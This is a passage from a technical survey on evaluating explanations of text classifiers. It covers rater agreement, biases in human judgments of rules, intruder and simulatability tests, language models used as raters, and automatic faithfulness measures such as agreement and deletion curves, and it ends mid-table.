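The average agreement is $P_o = (7 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/10 \approx 0.87$. Of the 30 verdicts, 25 are acceptances, so $P_e = (25/30)^2 + (5/30)^2 \approx 0.72$. Kappa is therefore about 0.52, which means the raters reached only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance, even though their average agreement was 87 per cent. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the raters were right, because they could all share the same prejudice.

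### Which of two equally good rules people prefer

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied such prejudices using 2,958 judgments from 390 crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Canada. People compared two learned rules in 2,056 of the judgments and assessed the relevance of single attributes or conditions in the other 902.

Fürnkranz and colleagues used rules from four domains: traffic accidents by country, the quality of living in cities, film ratings, and whether mushrooms are poisonous. They chose domains in which people would understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true. Most pairs had a short rule and a longer one that were about equally accurate and covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the longer one was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring,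 a single ring and a brown spore print. Because neither rule was better by the usual measures, the researchers could learn something about the raters from a consistent preference.

Participants received 7 cents per judgment and chose on a five-step scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The instructions defined "plausible" with dictionary entries and said they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct, although they could look up unclear conditions on Wikipedia. To take part, they had to pass a quiz with pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so the right answer was no preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues also excluded anyone who spent less than three minutes on a page.

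The table gives the correlation between the difference in length and the preference. It can range from −1 to 1 and is positive if people prefer longer rules. The last column comes from a second group, who had to pass a harder quiz about the word "and".

| Domain | Pairs of rules | Judgments (first group) | Correlation, first group | Correlation, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
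| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In the first group, which made 1,002 of the 2,958 judgments, people preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms and had no significant preference about length for traffic and films. They didn't prefer shorter rules in any domain, although researchers often treat short rules as the most interpretable. The strongest correlation comes from only ten pairs of rules. Because 25 people judged each pair, it is good evidence about those ten pairs, but it is much weaker evidence about mushroom rules in general.

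Longer rules may appeal to people because they describe more. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, "it has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but a list that also includes its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears describes it much better. They also cite a study by Kononenko (1993), in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short.

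This matters for the Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues, because its training can add conditions that don't improve a rule's accuracy but might still raise its ratings.

### Biases in judging rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration (1983), participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

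Adding a condition with "and" can't make a rule apply to more reviews, so the same mistake with rules would be to believe that "food bad and service not good" applies to more reviews than "food bad" because it sounds more like what a typical angry guest would write. But the longer rule may well be correct more often for the reviews it covers, so a person who prefers it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

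People may also misunderstand "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party isn't inviting only people who are both. A rater could similarly think that a rule about reviews with "bad food and bad service" covers reviews with either complaint. The second group's harder quiz therefore included rules with contradictory conditions, and the right answer was to prefer the other rule in the pair. In this group, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, so misunderstanding may explain part of it. However, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms, so those who passed may have been more careful overall. Anyone who wants ratings of the review rulebook would need a similar quiz, because four of its 12 rules require the food to be good, bad and unknown at once.

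Another bias is insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to trust a percentage without considering how many cases it comes from. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with the film rules by showing participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was correct. The rule "English-language film, therefore bad" was correct for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent. A longer rule, which also required that the film came out in 2010, was correct for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference is no evidence that the longer rule is better. Across all pairs, participants tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. Ignoring sample size favours long rules, which usually cover fewer cases and so can more easily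 reach a high percentage by luck.

The weak evidence effect works in the opposite direction, so an extra condition can make a rule less convincing. People sometimes become less convinced of something when they receive weak evidence for it. In an experiment by Martire and colleagues (2013), weak evidence of guilt made participants less inclined to believe that the accused was guilty. Similarly, if raters take "not bad" as faint praise, they might trust the rule "food good and ambience not bad, therefore positive" less than "food good, therefore positive".

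Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss this effect but didn't test it. They asked people how relevant individual conditions were and compared the answers with which rules people preferred. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule that contained the most relevant condition (correlation 0.31). For mushrooms, where people rated attributes such as "cap shape" instead of conditions, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant attribute but −0.11 for the average relevance of all attributes in the rule. One convincing condition may therefore be enough for people to accept a rule. Rule 2 of the review rulebook, for example, leads to "negative" and requires that the food is bad and the ambience is not. Raters might notice the bad food and not ask why the ambience must not be bad.

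According to the recognition heuristic, people who have heard of only one of two things assume that it ranks higher. For example, many would guess that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. People might rate a rule such as "host city of the Summer Olympics, therefore high quality of living" higher because everyone has heard of the Olympics. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how familiar each condition was from the links between Wikipedia pages, and found no significant relation with people's preferences. Links are a rough measure of familiarity, so the heuristic may still affect ratings. If it does, it should raise the ratings of all rules about restaurants, sensible or not, because everyone is familiar with food and service.

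People also prefer rules whose conditions are related in meaning. Fürnkranz and colleagues report from earlier work that people would accept a rule about cities that are a European capital of culture and have many book publishers, but would find it less plausible if it mentioned airlines instead of publishers. Gabriel and colleagues (2014) modified a rule learner to choose conditions with related meanings, and it lost little accuracy. Researchers can therefore make rules more coherent, and probably raise people's ratings of them, without improving their predictions.

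Fürnkranz and colleagues note that their study had no expert participants and should be repeated in other domains. It also didn't include rules about what a text contains. But it shows that people can clearly prefer one rule to another of equal quality, so a difference in ratings may not reflect a difference in quality.

### When authors rate their own results

Rating studies for text classifiers are often much smaller, and the raters are often the authors. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) used a language model to write rules for telling similar product categories apart, such as women's Western wear and women's ethnic wear. The model writes the rules as short passages of prose, not logical formulas, based on examples that a classifier got wrong. The rules then become part of the classifier's instructions.

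The three authors independently judged 50 rules drawn at random from those for the online shop Flipkart. They rejected any rule that was incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful, and on average they accepted 87.3 per cent. Random sampling is better than printing a few good examples, but the raters also saw some of the misclassified products and the language model's notes on them. The model had written the rules from such notes, so a rule could look right because it summarised the notes well, even if it failed on other products.

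Gupta and colleagues describe no weak or random rules for comparison and report no measure of agreement, so the 87.3 per cent acceptance rate is hard to interpret. It represents 131 acceptances and 19 rejections. At one extreme, all three authors could have rejected the same six rules and one author a seventh, which would give a kappa of 0.94. At the other, 19 different rules could have received one rejection each, which would give a kappa of −0.15 and mean that all three authors approved only 31 of the 50 rules. Gupta and colleagues recommend that experts approve the rules before anyone uses them where mistakes would be serious.

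More specific questions can make author ratings more useful. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 proposes concepts and scores them for each text, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the answer. Three of the authors checked the concepts for six datasets against five criteria and settled disagreements by majority vote. On relevance alone, the concepts would have looked almost perfect, because the raters considered only 1 per cent irrelevant to the task. But they also judged 25 per cent redundant and found that 15 per cent leaked the label, which here means that the concept was more or less the classification task itself.

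Leakage is a particular problem for ratings because it makes a concept more plausible. In five runs on the CEBaB restaurant reviews, the two most accurate models used concepts such as "Overall Restaurant Quality". Raters would likely accept a rule like "overall quality good, therefore positive", but it doesn't explain why the reviewer liked the restaurant.

Ludan and colleagues also recruited 98 students from a graduate AI class, who scored concepts in individual texts for extra credit. For a typical concept in the restaurant reviews, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the students 89 per cent of the time. In a dataset of real and fake news, the figure was 55 per cent. One difficult concept was "Fact Checking". GPT-4 answered that a text could be checked, although it had no access to outside sources. A concept can therefore sound sensible even when the model cannot detect it reliably. Neither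 the researchers nor the students appear to have judged random concepts for comparison.

### Finding the item that does not belong

In an intruder test, people answer a question that has a correct answer instead of giving an opinion. Chang and colleagues (2009) introduced a well-known version in *Reading Tea Leaves*, a study of topic models, which find themes in large collections of text. Participants saw five words from one topic and one from elsewhere, and had to find the odd one out. "Apple" is easy to spot in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but if a topic has no recognisable theme, people can only guess. Models that were better at predicting unseen text did not necessarily have topics that made more sense to people.

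Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, applied such a test to concepts. Their system, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts without any concept labels, and each concept highlights certain words in a text. They recruited 42 people through the survey platform Prolific, showed them four texts with highlighted passages, and asked them to find the text whose highlights belonged to a different concept from the rest. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On the CEBaB reviews, participants chose the correct text in 76.7 per cent of cases for ECO-Concept, and in 50 to 66.7 per cent for three rival methods.

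ECO-Concept also came first on the other six datasets, but some of its leads are small. Each figure comes from about 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts, so ECO-Concept beat its closest rival by six answers on the restaurant reviews and by only one on a dataset of Twitter news. The consistent ranking across seven datasets is better evidence than any one of these differences. The comparison with rivals shows only which method did best. Testing people on random groups of passages would have shown how often they can find an intruder when no concept links the passages, for example because one text is longer or has a different tone.

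Tone is a serious problem with reviews. If three passages praise the food and the intruder complains about the service, people can identify the intruder by its tone alone. A stricter test would use four reviews with the same overall rating. The same method could test whole rules, using three positive reviews that satisfy a rule for "positive" and one positive review that doesn't. If people can't find the intruder even after careful reading, the rule probably doesn't describe a group they would recognise. But a perfect score would show only that people can recognise the group, not that its common features explain the label.

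### Showing only the strongest examples

Sun and colleagues also showed their participants a summary of each concept and the three texts in which it was most active. Participants then rated the concept from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and ease of understanding. ECO-Concept again scored highest.

The strongest examples can make a concept look much better than it is. Suppose a concept responds to 1,000 reviews, and the three strongest responses are all to complaints about rude waiters. Raters who see only those three will find "service bad" a clear and consistent concept. But if only 400 of the reviews complain about the service and the rest are just unfavourable, the concept is closer to general dissatisfaction. Raters could notice this only if they saw examples from the whole range, including weak responses and texts to which the concept doesn't respond.

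Rules have a similar problem, which is worse when a neural network selects the rule for each text. In the earlier invented example of rule 3, if raters see only reviews for which the selector picked the rule, nine out of ten will support it. If they see a random sample of all the reviews that satisfy the rule, three out of four will contradict it. Both samples are valid for different purposes, so researchers should report which one they used.

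### Language models as raters

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models to judge concepts. Sun and colleagues do this during training. GPT-4o reads the ten strongest examples of a concept and either summarises what they have in common or reports no relation. If it finds one, GPT-4o mini uses the summary to mark the related words in other texts, and training pushes the concept towards those words, which makes it easier for a language model to describe.

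To check the language models' judgment, Sun and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the summaries. Average agreement ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 out of 5 across the datasets. But the raters saw each summary together with the strongest examples, and agreeing with a suggested summary is easier than coming up with the same one independently. Sun and colleagues don't mention including false summaries, which would have shown how readily the raters agreed. By comparison, the language model found a clear meaning in only 60 per cent of ECO-Concept's concepts for the restaurant reviews.

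In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) name concepts only after their model has learned them. Two language models propose names for each concept, and a third acts as referee. The language models work from phrases that activate the concept strongly, contrasting phrases and example texts. Three independent audit passes over 100 sampled concepts per task then check whether this evidence supports the names. The main description of the audit doesn't mention including deliberately wrong names to test whether it can catch mistakes.

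Including the contrasting phrases is better than showing only the strongest examples. Repeating the audit can reveal verdicts that change between passes, but not a bias that all passes share. If one language model carried out all three passes, it might accept the same convincing but wrong name each time. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that generated names "can sound plausible even when the supporting evidence is weak". They use the names only as an aid to inspection, and test separately whether the model uses the concepts.

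### What a high rating establishes

Suppose a hundred people rate rule 9 of the review rulebook, "food not bad, ambience not bad and noise unknown, therefore positive", and give it an average of 4.5 out of 5. This would show that the rule matches what they expect of a positive review, or at least that nothing in it bothers them. If they also gave low ratings to the same rule with the class reversed, that would show they had read it properly.

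The rating would establish much less about the model. A rule that people find acceptable is some evidence that training picked up a sensible pattern, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people would accept a random rule. The raters also can't see the rule selector, so they would give rule 9 the same score whether the model applied it to every positive review or never used it.

A low rating is just as ambiguous, since people may reject a rule because it is wrong or because it accurately describes something odd in the data or the model. If a classifier treats reviews differently when they don't mention noise, a faithful rulebook has to include that condition, even if it looks strange. Researchers who keep only the rules people like would then remove the rules that reveal such oddities.

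## Testing whether people can use the rules

When the correct rule is unknown, nobody can check whether a person's rating of a rule is right. But researchers can give people a task that has a correct answer, such as predicting what the model will output for a new review, and then run the model to check their answers.

Ratings are also a poor substitute for such a test. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to rate explanations of a model's outputs from 1 to 7 and to use them to predict other outputs. In 640 answers about film reviews, they found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. They estimate that the share of correct predictions is between 2.9 percentage points lower and 5.2 points higher with explanations rated 5 than with those rated 4. An explanation that combined four methods received some of the highest ratings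 but didn't clearly help people predict the model's outputs.

### The main tasks

| Task | What people see | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | explained examples, then a new text | the model's output for the new text |
| Counterfactual simulation | a text, its output and an explanation, then an edited version of the text | the model's output for the edited version |
| Finding a bad feature | an explanation of a model that relies on something irrelevant | the irrelevant feature |
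| Choosing a model | explanations of two models | the model that works better on new data |

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output for a text after seeing an explanation for that same text. With concept rules this would make the task trivial, because a rule such as "food bad and service not good, therefore negative" ends with the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explain one set of texts and test people on another.

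The two simulation tasks measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's outputs. Comprehensibility is how well they can understand and apply a rule themselves. A person might apply "food bad, therefore negative" to a hundred reviews without a mistake and still predict the model's outputs badly, because the rule selector often picks a different rule. A simulation test would reveal this, but a comprehensibility test would not. People can also learn to predict a model that relies on an accidental pattern in its dataset, so good predictions don't show that the rules are right about restaurants.

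### The simulatability score

People can predict many outputs without any explanation, so the score counts only the improvement:

$$S=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Each accuracy is the share of texts for which the person's prediction matches the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same difference, but a trained neural network makes the predictions instead of a person.

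Suppose a participant predicts the outputs for 40 reviews and gets 32 right without the rules and 34 right with them. Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, so the score is 5 percentage points. If researchers reported only the 85 per cent, the rules would seem far more useful than they were.

The rulebook that Debot and colleagues printed for restaurant reviews would probably score close to zero. For 75 of the 81 combinations of aspects, its rules with real conditions fit both classes or neither, so participants would have to rely on their impression of the review. That would often lead them to the right answer, because the model usually classifies reviews correctly.

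### Finding a planted word

Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*, tested whether people could use rules to find a bad feature and choose the better of two models. A Logic Explained Network is a neural network that learns to rely on a few inputs, so researchers can extract short rules from it. It can classify texts itself or explain another classifier by imitating it. The inputs here were words in programming questions from Stack Overflow, and the classes were tags such as "C#" and "Python".

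Jain and colleagues' version, LENp, also checks whether each condition makes the prediction more or less likely. In their example, a question mentions .NET but not C#, yet the classifier tags it "C#". The original method gives the explanation "not C# and .NET". LENp reverses each condition in turn and drops "not C#" because adding the word "C#" would make the tag more likely.

Jain and colleagues compared LENp with LIME, a widely used method that gives each word a weight for or against a class. The 26 respondents were students and researchers, of whom 13 had experience in machine learning, 10 in computer science and 3 in neither. For one task, Jain and colleagues altered the training data so that a classifier wrongly associated the word "add" with C#. Respondents had to use an explanation of the whole classifier to name the word it should ignore. For the other task, Jain and colleagues added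 noise to the training data of one of two classifiers, and respondents had to decide which classifier would work better on new questions.

| Task | With LIME | With LENp |
|---|---|---|
| Find the planted word | 61.5% (16 people) | 84.6% (22 people) |
| Choose the more general classifier | 50.0% (13 people) | 73.1% (19 people) |

A sample of 26 is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely, because the margin of error on each percentage is between 14 and 19 points. When respondents chose between two classifiers, guessing would have produced 13 correct answers on average, the same number they achieved with LIME. Guessing would produce 19 or more correct answers only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the LENp rules probably helped.

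The evidence that LENp is better than LIME is weaker. Judging by the percentages, all 26 people answered with both methods, so the comparison depends on those who succeeded with only one of them. If six people found the planted word only with LENp and nobody only with LIME, a result this one-sided would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If eight found it only with LENp and two only with LIME, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be 11 per cent. The order of the questions could also matter, because anyone who had found "add" with one explanation would know what to look for in the other.

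Everyone also looked for the same word and compared the same two classifiers, and more respondents wouldn't solve that problem. Testing a thousand people could show precisely how easy "add" is to find, but other words might be harder. Most programmers would notice that "add" has no special connection with C#. But a condition such as "noise unknown" stands out less in a rule about restaurants, and readers may not recognise it as an accident of the data.

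People can find a bad feature only if the explanation includes it. Jain and colleagues tested automatically whether it does. They trained a model on data in which added noise words often occurred with certain tags, then checked whether the model's overall explanation revealed the noise. They did this 20 times with the bias set at 30 per cent of the training data and 20 times with it set at 35 per cent. LENp revealed the noise in 80 per cent of runs at the lower setting and 95 per cent at the higher one, compared with 10 and 55 per cent for the original method and 5 and 25 per cent for the better version of LIME.

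### An early comparison of tasks

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine methods that explain a neural network by selecting words or phrases from the text, including two that selected them at random. For each task and dataset they used 100 texts, half of which the network had misclassified. A confident answer added 1 point to a method's score if it was correct and subtracted 1 if it was wrong, and a hesitant answer counted half as much. A score near 0 therefore means that people did no better than guessing.

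In one task, participants saw the top three phrases or words and guessed which class the network had predicted. For Amazon product reviews, LIME scored 0.69 and random words scored 0.06. On the reviews that the network had misclassified, where participants had to guess the same wrong class, LIME scored 0.64.

In another task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants the same review with highlights from two networks, one deliberately undertrained, and asked them to choose the more reasonable network. LIME scored −0.02. The best method scored 0.07, which was not significantly better than random highlighting. LIME therefore let people work out which class a network had chosen, but not which network was better trained.

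Participants also had to identify the true class of texts the network was uncertain about. They saw the predicted class, its probability, and evidence for and against it, but not the text. On product reviews, every method, including the random ones, scored around 0.5 when the network was right and around −0.5 when it was wrong. Most participants evidently followed the prediction whatever evidence they saw.

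### Guessing the label from the explanation

LIME's success at conveying the class points to a problem with sentiment data. Many of the words a classifier relies on are themselves positive or negative. Anyone who sees "dull", "tedious" and "waste" will guess that the model's output was "negative" without learning anything else about the model.

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use learned concepts to predict a language model's output. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, sorts the model's internal representations of words into groups, which serve as concepts. To explain an output, it takes the word that contributed most and displays the other words in its group as a word cloud. Fourteen people saw the word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, but not the sentences themselves, and guessed whether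 the model had labelled each one positive or negative. They matched the model 78.20 per cent of the time, compared with 54.14 per cent for a rival method based on clustering and 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The model had misclassified about half of the sentences. Garg and colleagues argue that people could therefore recover the model's output even when it was wrong, and that the concepts reflect its internal logic. However, the 78.20 per cent (208 of 266 answers) covers all the sentences together. If the model had classified ten sentences correctly and everyone matched it on those, people would have matched it in only 68 of the 126 answers about its mistakes, or 54 per cent. The true figure may be higher, but supporting the claim requires a separate result for the mistakes.

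The effective sample is also smaller than the number of answers, because nearly all participants agreed on most word clouds (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.864). The overall result probably comes from about 15 sentences on which almost everyone matched the model and four on which almost everyone chose the opposite.

Even a perfect result could mean that the word clouds convey only the sentiment. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the word "entertainment" in a negative review belongs to a group in which 91 per cent of the words come from negative reviews. In a positive review, it belongs to a group in which 97 per cent come from positive reviews. A word cloud from either group would reveal the label but not what the reviewer liked or disliked. The concept "Overall Restaurant Quality", which Ludan and colleagues found in some of their models, would do very well in such a test for the same reason.

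### Testing people on the model's mistakes

If people can see the text, they can also ignore the explanation and decide for themselves whether the review is positive. Let $a$ be the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and $h$ the share that the person does. If the person is equally good at texts the model gets right and wrong, and there are two classes, the person will match the model's output with probability

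$$ah+(1-a)(1-h).$$

If a model is right 85 per cent of the time and a person is right 95 per cent of the time, the person can correctly predict 81.5 per cent of the model's answers by giving what they think is the true label. They would appear to understand the model well without knowing anything about it. If researchers choose the test texts so that the model is right about exactly half of them, this score becomes 50 per cent however accurate the person is, so knowing the true label no longer helps. Using only the model's mistakes would be riskier, because participants who noticed could always give the opposite of the true label.

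People and models tend to find the same texts difficult. Suppose a person correctly labels 95 per cent of the texts that the model gets right, but only 70 per cent of those it gets wrong. On a set with equal numbers of each, the person will match the model 62.5 per cent of the time without any explanation. Researchers therefore still need to subtract this rate from the rate with explanations.

Hase and Bansal did both. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new texts. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. Correct and incorrect outputs of both classes were equally common. In total, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics gave more than 2,100 answers. The tasks used film reviews and a table of personal data from which a model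 predicted income.

None of the five methods clearly helped with the film reviews. Anchor, the most relevant method here, produces rules about words, such as "if the review contains this word, the output is almost always positive". It raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.4 points, so the true effect could be moderately helpful or harmful. LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 points on the reviews but by 11.3 points on the income data, the only clear improvement for any one method on one type of data. Participants studied the examples twice, so part of any improvement could also come from practice.

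One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why a rule may not help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule had "bittersweet" as its only condition. They then changed several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", and the model labelled the new sentence negative. The rule doesn't apply to the new sentence, so it doesn't help people predict the label. People given explanations from the various methods answered correctly only 7 times out of 13.

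Researchers can also record whether each answer matches the model's and whether it is correct. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this in a test where participants choose the species of birds in photographs. If both rates rise together, the explanations may only be helping people recognise birds. People have learned something about the model if they match it more often on its mistakes.

Balancing the texts doesn't help if the explanation itself reveals the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for this by separating explanations according to whether a language model can predict the output from the explanation alone. The adjusted score is the average of the two groups' accuracy improvements, with each group weighted equally. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and improve accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten don't improve it at all. The ordinary score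 is 27 points and the adjusted score is 15.

This correction becomes unreliable if nearly all explanations give away the answer. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, about 97 per cent of the explanations written by people did, so half of the adjusted score would depend on the remaining 3 per cent. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can make the averaging ineffective. Concept rules for reviews would be an extreme case, because most people would guess the class from "food bad and service not good" even without the words "therefore negative".

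### Language models instead of people

Tests with people are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as participants to compare methods that find concepts inside a trained classifier. It usually described each concept by the words that activate it most. The language model receives a description of the task and, in most versions, a list of the important concepts for each class. It may then see 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier is wrong about half of the 40 texts.

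When GPT-4o-mini was given examples and real class names, adding concepts from the three best methods barely changed its accuracy, lowering it by 0.3 percentage points on average. Poché and colleagues suspect that it classified the texts without using the concepts, so they replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". The same concepts then improved accuracy by 5.8 points.

Across all settings, the best method was non-negative matrix factorization, which represents each text as a sum of concepts with no negative amounts. It did better than no explanation in about 65 per cent of comparisons. Two other standard methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues didn't test people. They cite De Bona and colleagues (2024) as evidence that results from language models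 tend to correlate with results from people, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods similarly.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, found serious problems with the approach. Language models given only the task and the real class names, without examples or explanations, still matched more than 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. Always giving the true label would match only 50 per cent, so the models must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it. Telling them to imitate another classifier generally lowered the scores.

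The content of the explanations mattered surprisingly little. For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance, which suggests that easy sentiment tasks are a poor choice for this kind of test.

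Hiding the class names caused a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a useless method whose only concepts are the classes themselves, so its explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method, because the language model could work out what the hidden names stood for and then classify the texts itself. They recommend including such a method in every test with hidden names. The language models in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step. Stronger models may make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at classifying the texts without explanations.

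### Edits that separate the rule from common sense

Restaurant reviews allow a more demanding test, because CEBaB contains pairs of reviews that differ in only one aspect. Researchers could show people a review, the model's output and the selected rule, then ask them to predict the output for the edited version. The choice of edit matters. Suppose the selected rule is rule 9, "food not bad, ambience not bad and noise unknown, therefore positive". If the edit makes the food bad, the rule no longer applies, but most people would expect a less favourable output even without seeing the rule.

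An edit that adds praise for the quiet room is more informative. It changes the noise from unknown to good, so rule 9 no longer applies, even though the review is more favourable. People who rely on the rule should predict that the model will no longer call the review positive, while those who rely on common sense should predict that it still will. If the model's output stays positive, the selector must have switched to rule 8, the only rule for "positive" that a review mentioning noise can satisfy. People would then predict the model's output better without the rule, and the simulatability score would be negative.

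## Automatic measures of whether the rules describe the model

Besides testing people, researchers use measures computed automatically from the model, the explanation and a set of texts. Most of these concern faithfulness.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), who study image models in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, agree with Yang, Du and Hu that models with a built-in explanation need no faithfulness check. This applies only to the last step of the Memory Reasoner, so any doubts concern the encoder and the selector. When rules approximate another classifier, as those of a Logic Explained Network can, even the last step needs a check, because the approximation may be poor.

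The same division exists in models that use a weighted sum instead of a rule. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, proposed LICEM, in which a network calculates new weights for every text. With two classes, the output is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_j w_j(x)\,c_j+b(x)\Bigr),$$

where $c_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $w_j(x)$ is its weight for the text $x$, $b(x)$ is a base value, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. In one of their examples, a patient reports that a drug has side effects but adds that most other medications have them too. LICEM detects the side effects and gives them a low weight, so it classifies the review as positive. Anyone can check the sum, but the decision that side effects hardly matter here comes from the network that read the text. If even one concept has a score above zero, a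 suitable weight for it can produce any output.

### Agreement between the rules and the model

The simplest measure requires a set of texts, the model's output for each, and the output that follows from the rules. Agreement, also known as fidelity, is the share of texts for which the two are the same:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[r(x_n)=f(x_n)\bigr].$$

Here $r(x_n)$ is the class according to the rules, $f(x_n)$ is the class according to the model, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The measure doesn't use the true labels, so rules that always match the model, even when it is wrong, get a perfect score.

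Accuracy figures don't show how often the rules agree with the model. In Yang's CLMN, the direct route is 69.26 per cent accurate and the rules are 65.35 per cent accurate. The two could agree on as few as 34.61 per cent of reviews, if they made their mistakes on different reviews, or as many as 96.09 per cent, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible.

Agreement can also be high when the rules don't describe how the model decides. If a model labels 80 per cent of texts positive, the rule "always positive" agrees with it 80 per cent of the time. And if the rules and the model are each 95 per cent accurate, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of the texts, even if the rules depend on what a text says about the food and the model depends on the number of exclamation marks.

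For the Memory Reasoner, agreement is perfect by definition if the selector counts as part of the explanation. Without the selector, agreement cannot be calculated, because many reviews satisfy printed rules for both classes.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use a version of agreement that tests concepts instead of rules. They replace the classifier's internal representation of a text with a reconstruction made only from the learned concepts, then run the remaining layers on it. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts for which the predicted class stays the same. A high value means that the reconstruction retains enough information for the classifier to predict the same class for most texts. It doesn't mean that a person could work out the class from the concepts, because the remaining layers still do that step.

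### Deletion curves

Deletion measures start from the idea that if a feature is important, the output should change when it disappears. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe several. The inputs are a text of $L$ words, a ranking of the words by importance, and the probability $f(x)$ that the model gives to a class. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in this probability as the words disappear one after another, the most important first:

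$$\kappa=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(\tilde x^{(l)})\bigr],$$

where $\tilde x^{(l)}$ is the text without its $l$ most important words. Sufficiency uses the same formula, but $\tilde x^{(l)}$ then contains only those $l$ words, so a low value is better. Simpler measures record whether the class changes without the top word, or what share of the words has to go before it changes.

Jain and colleagues used a related measure for LENp, their method for extracting rules about words in programming questions. They change the features in order of importance and calculate the area under the curve of the model's output:

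$$\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{k=2}^{D}\frac{f(y^{(k-1)})+f(y^{(k)})}{2}.$$

$D$ is the number of features and $y^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ changes. Suppose there are four features and the output after each change is 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.17. If a different ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is about 0.67. Both curves end at 0.1 because all the features have changed by then, but the first curve drops sooner because its ranking puts the decisive feature first.

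The next table gives the results for explanations of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Each figure is an average over 100 questions, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Area under the deletion curve | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Logic Explained Network | 0.499 | 0 |
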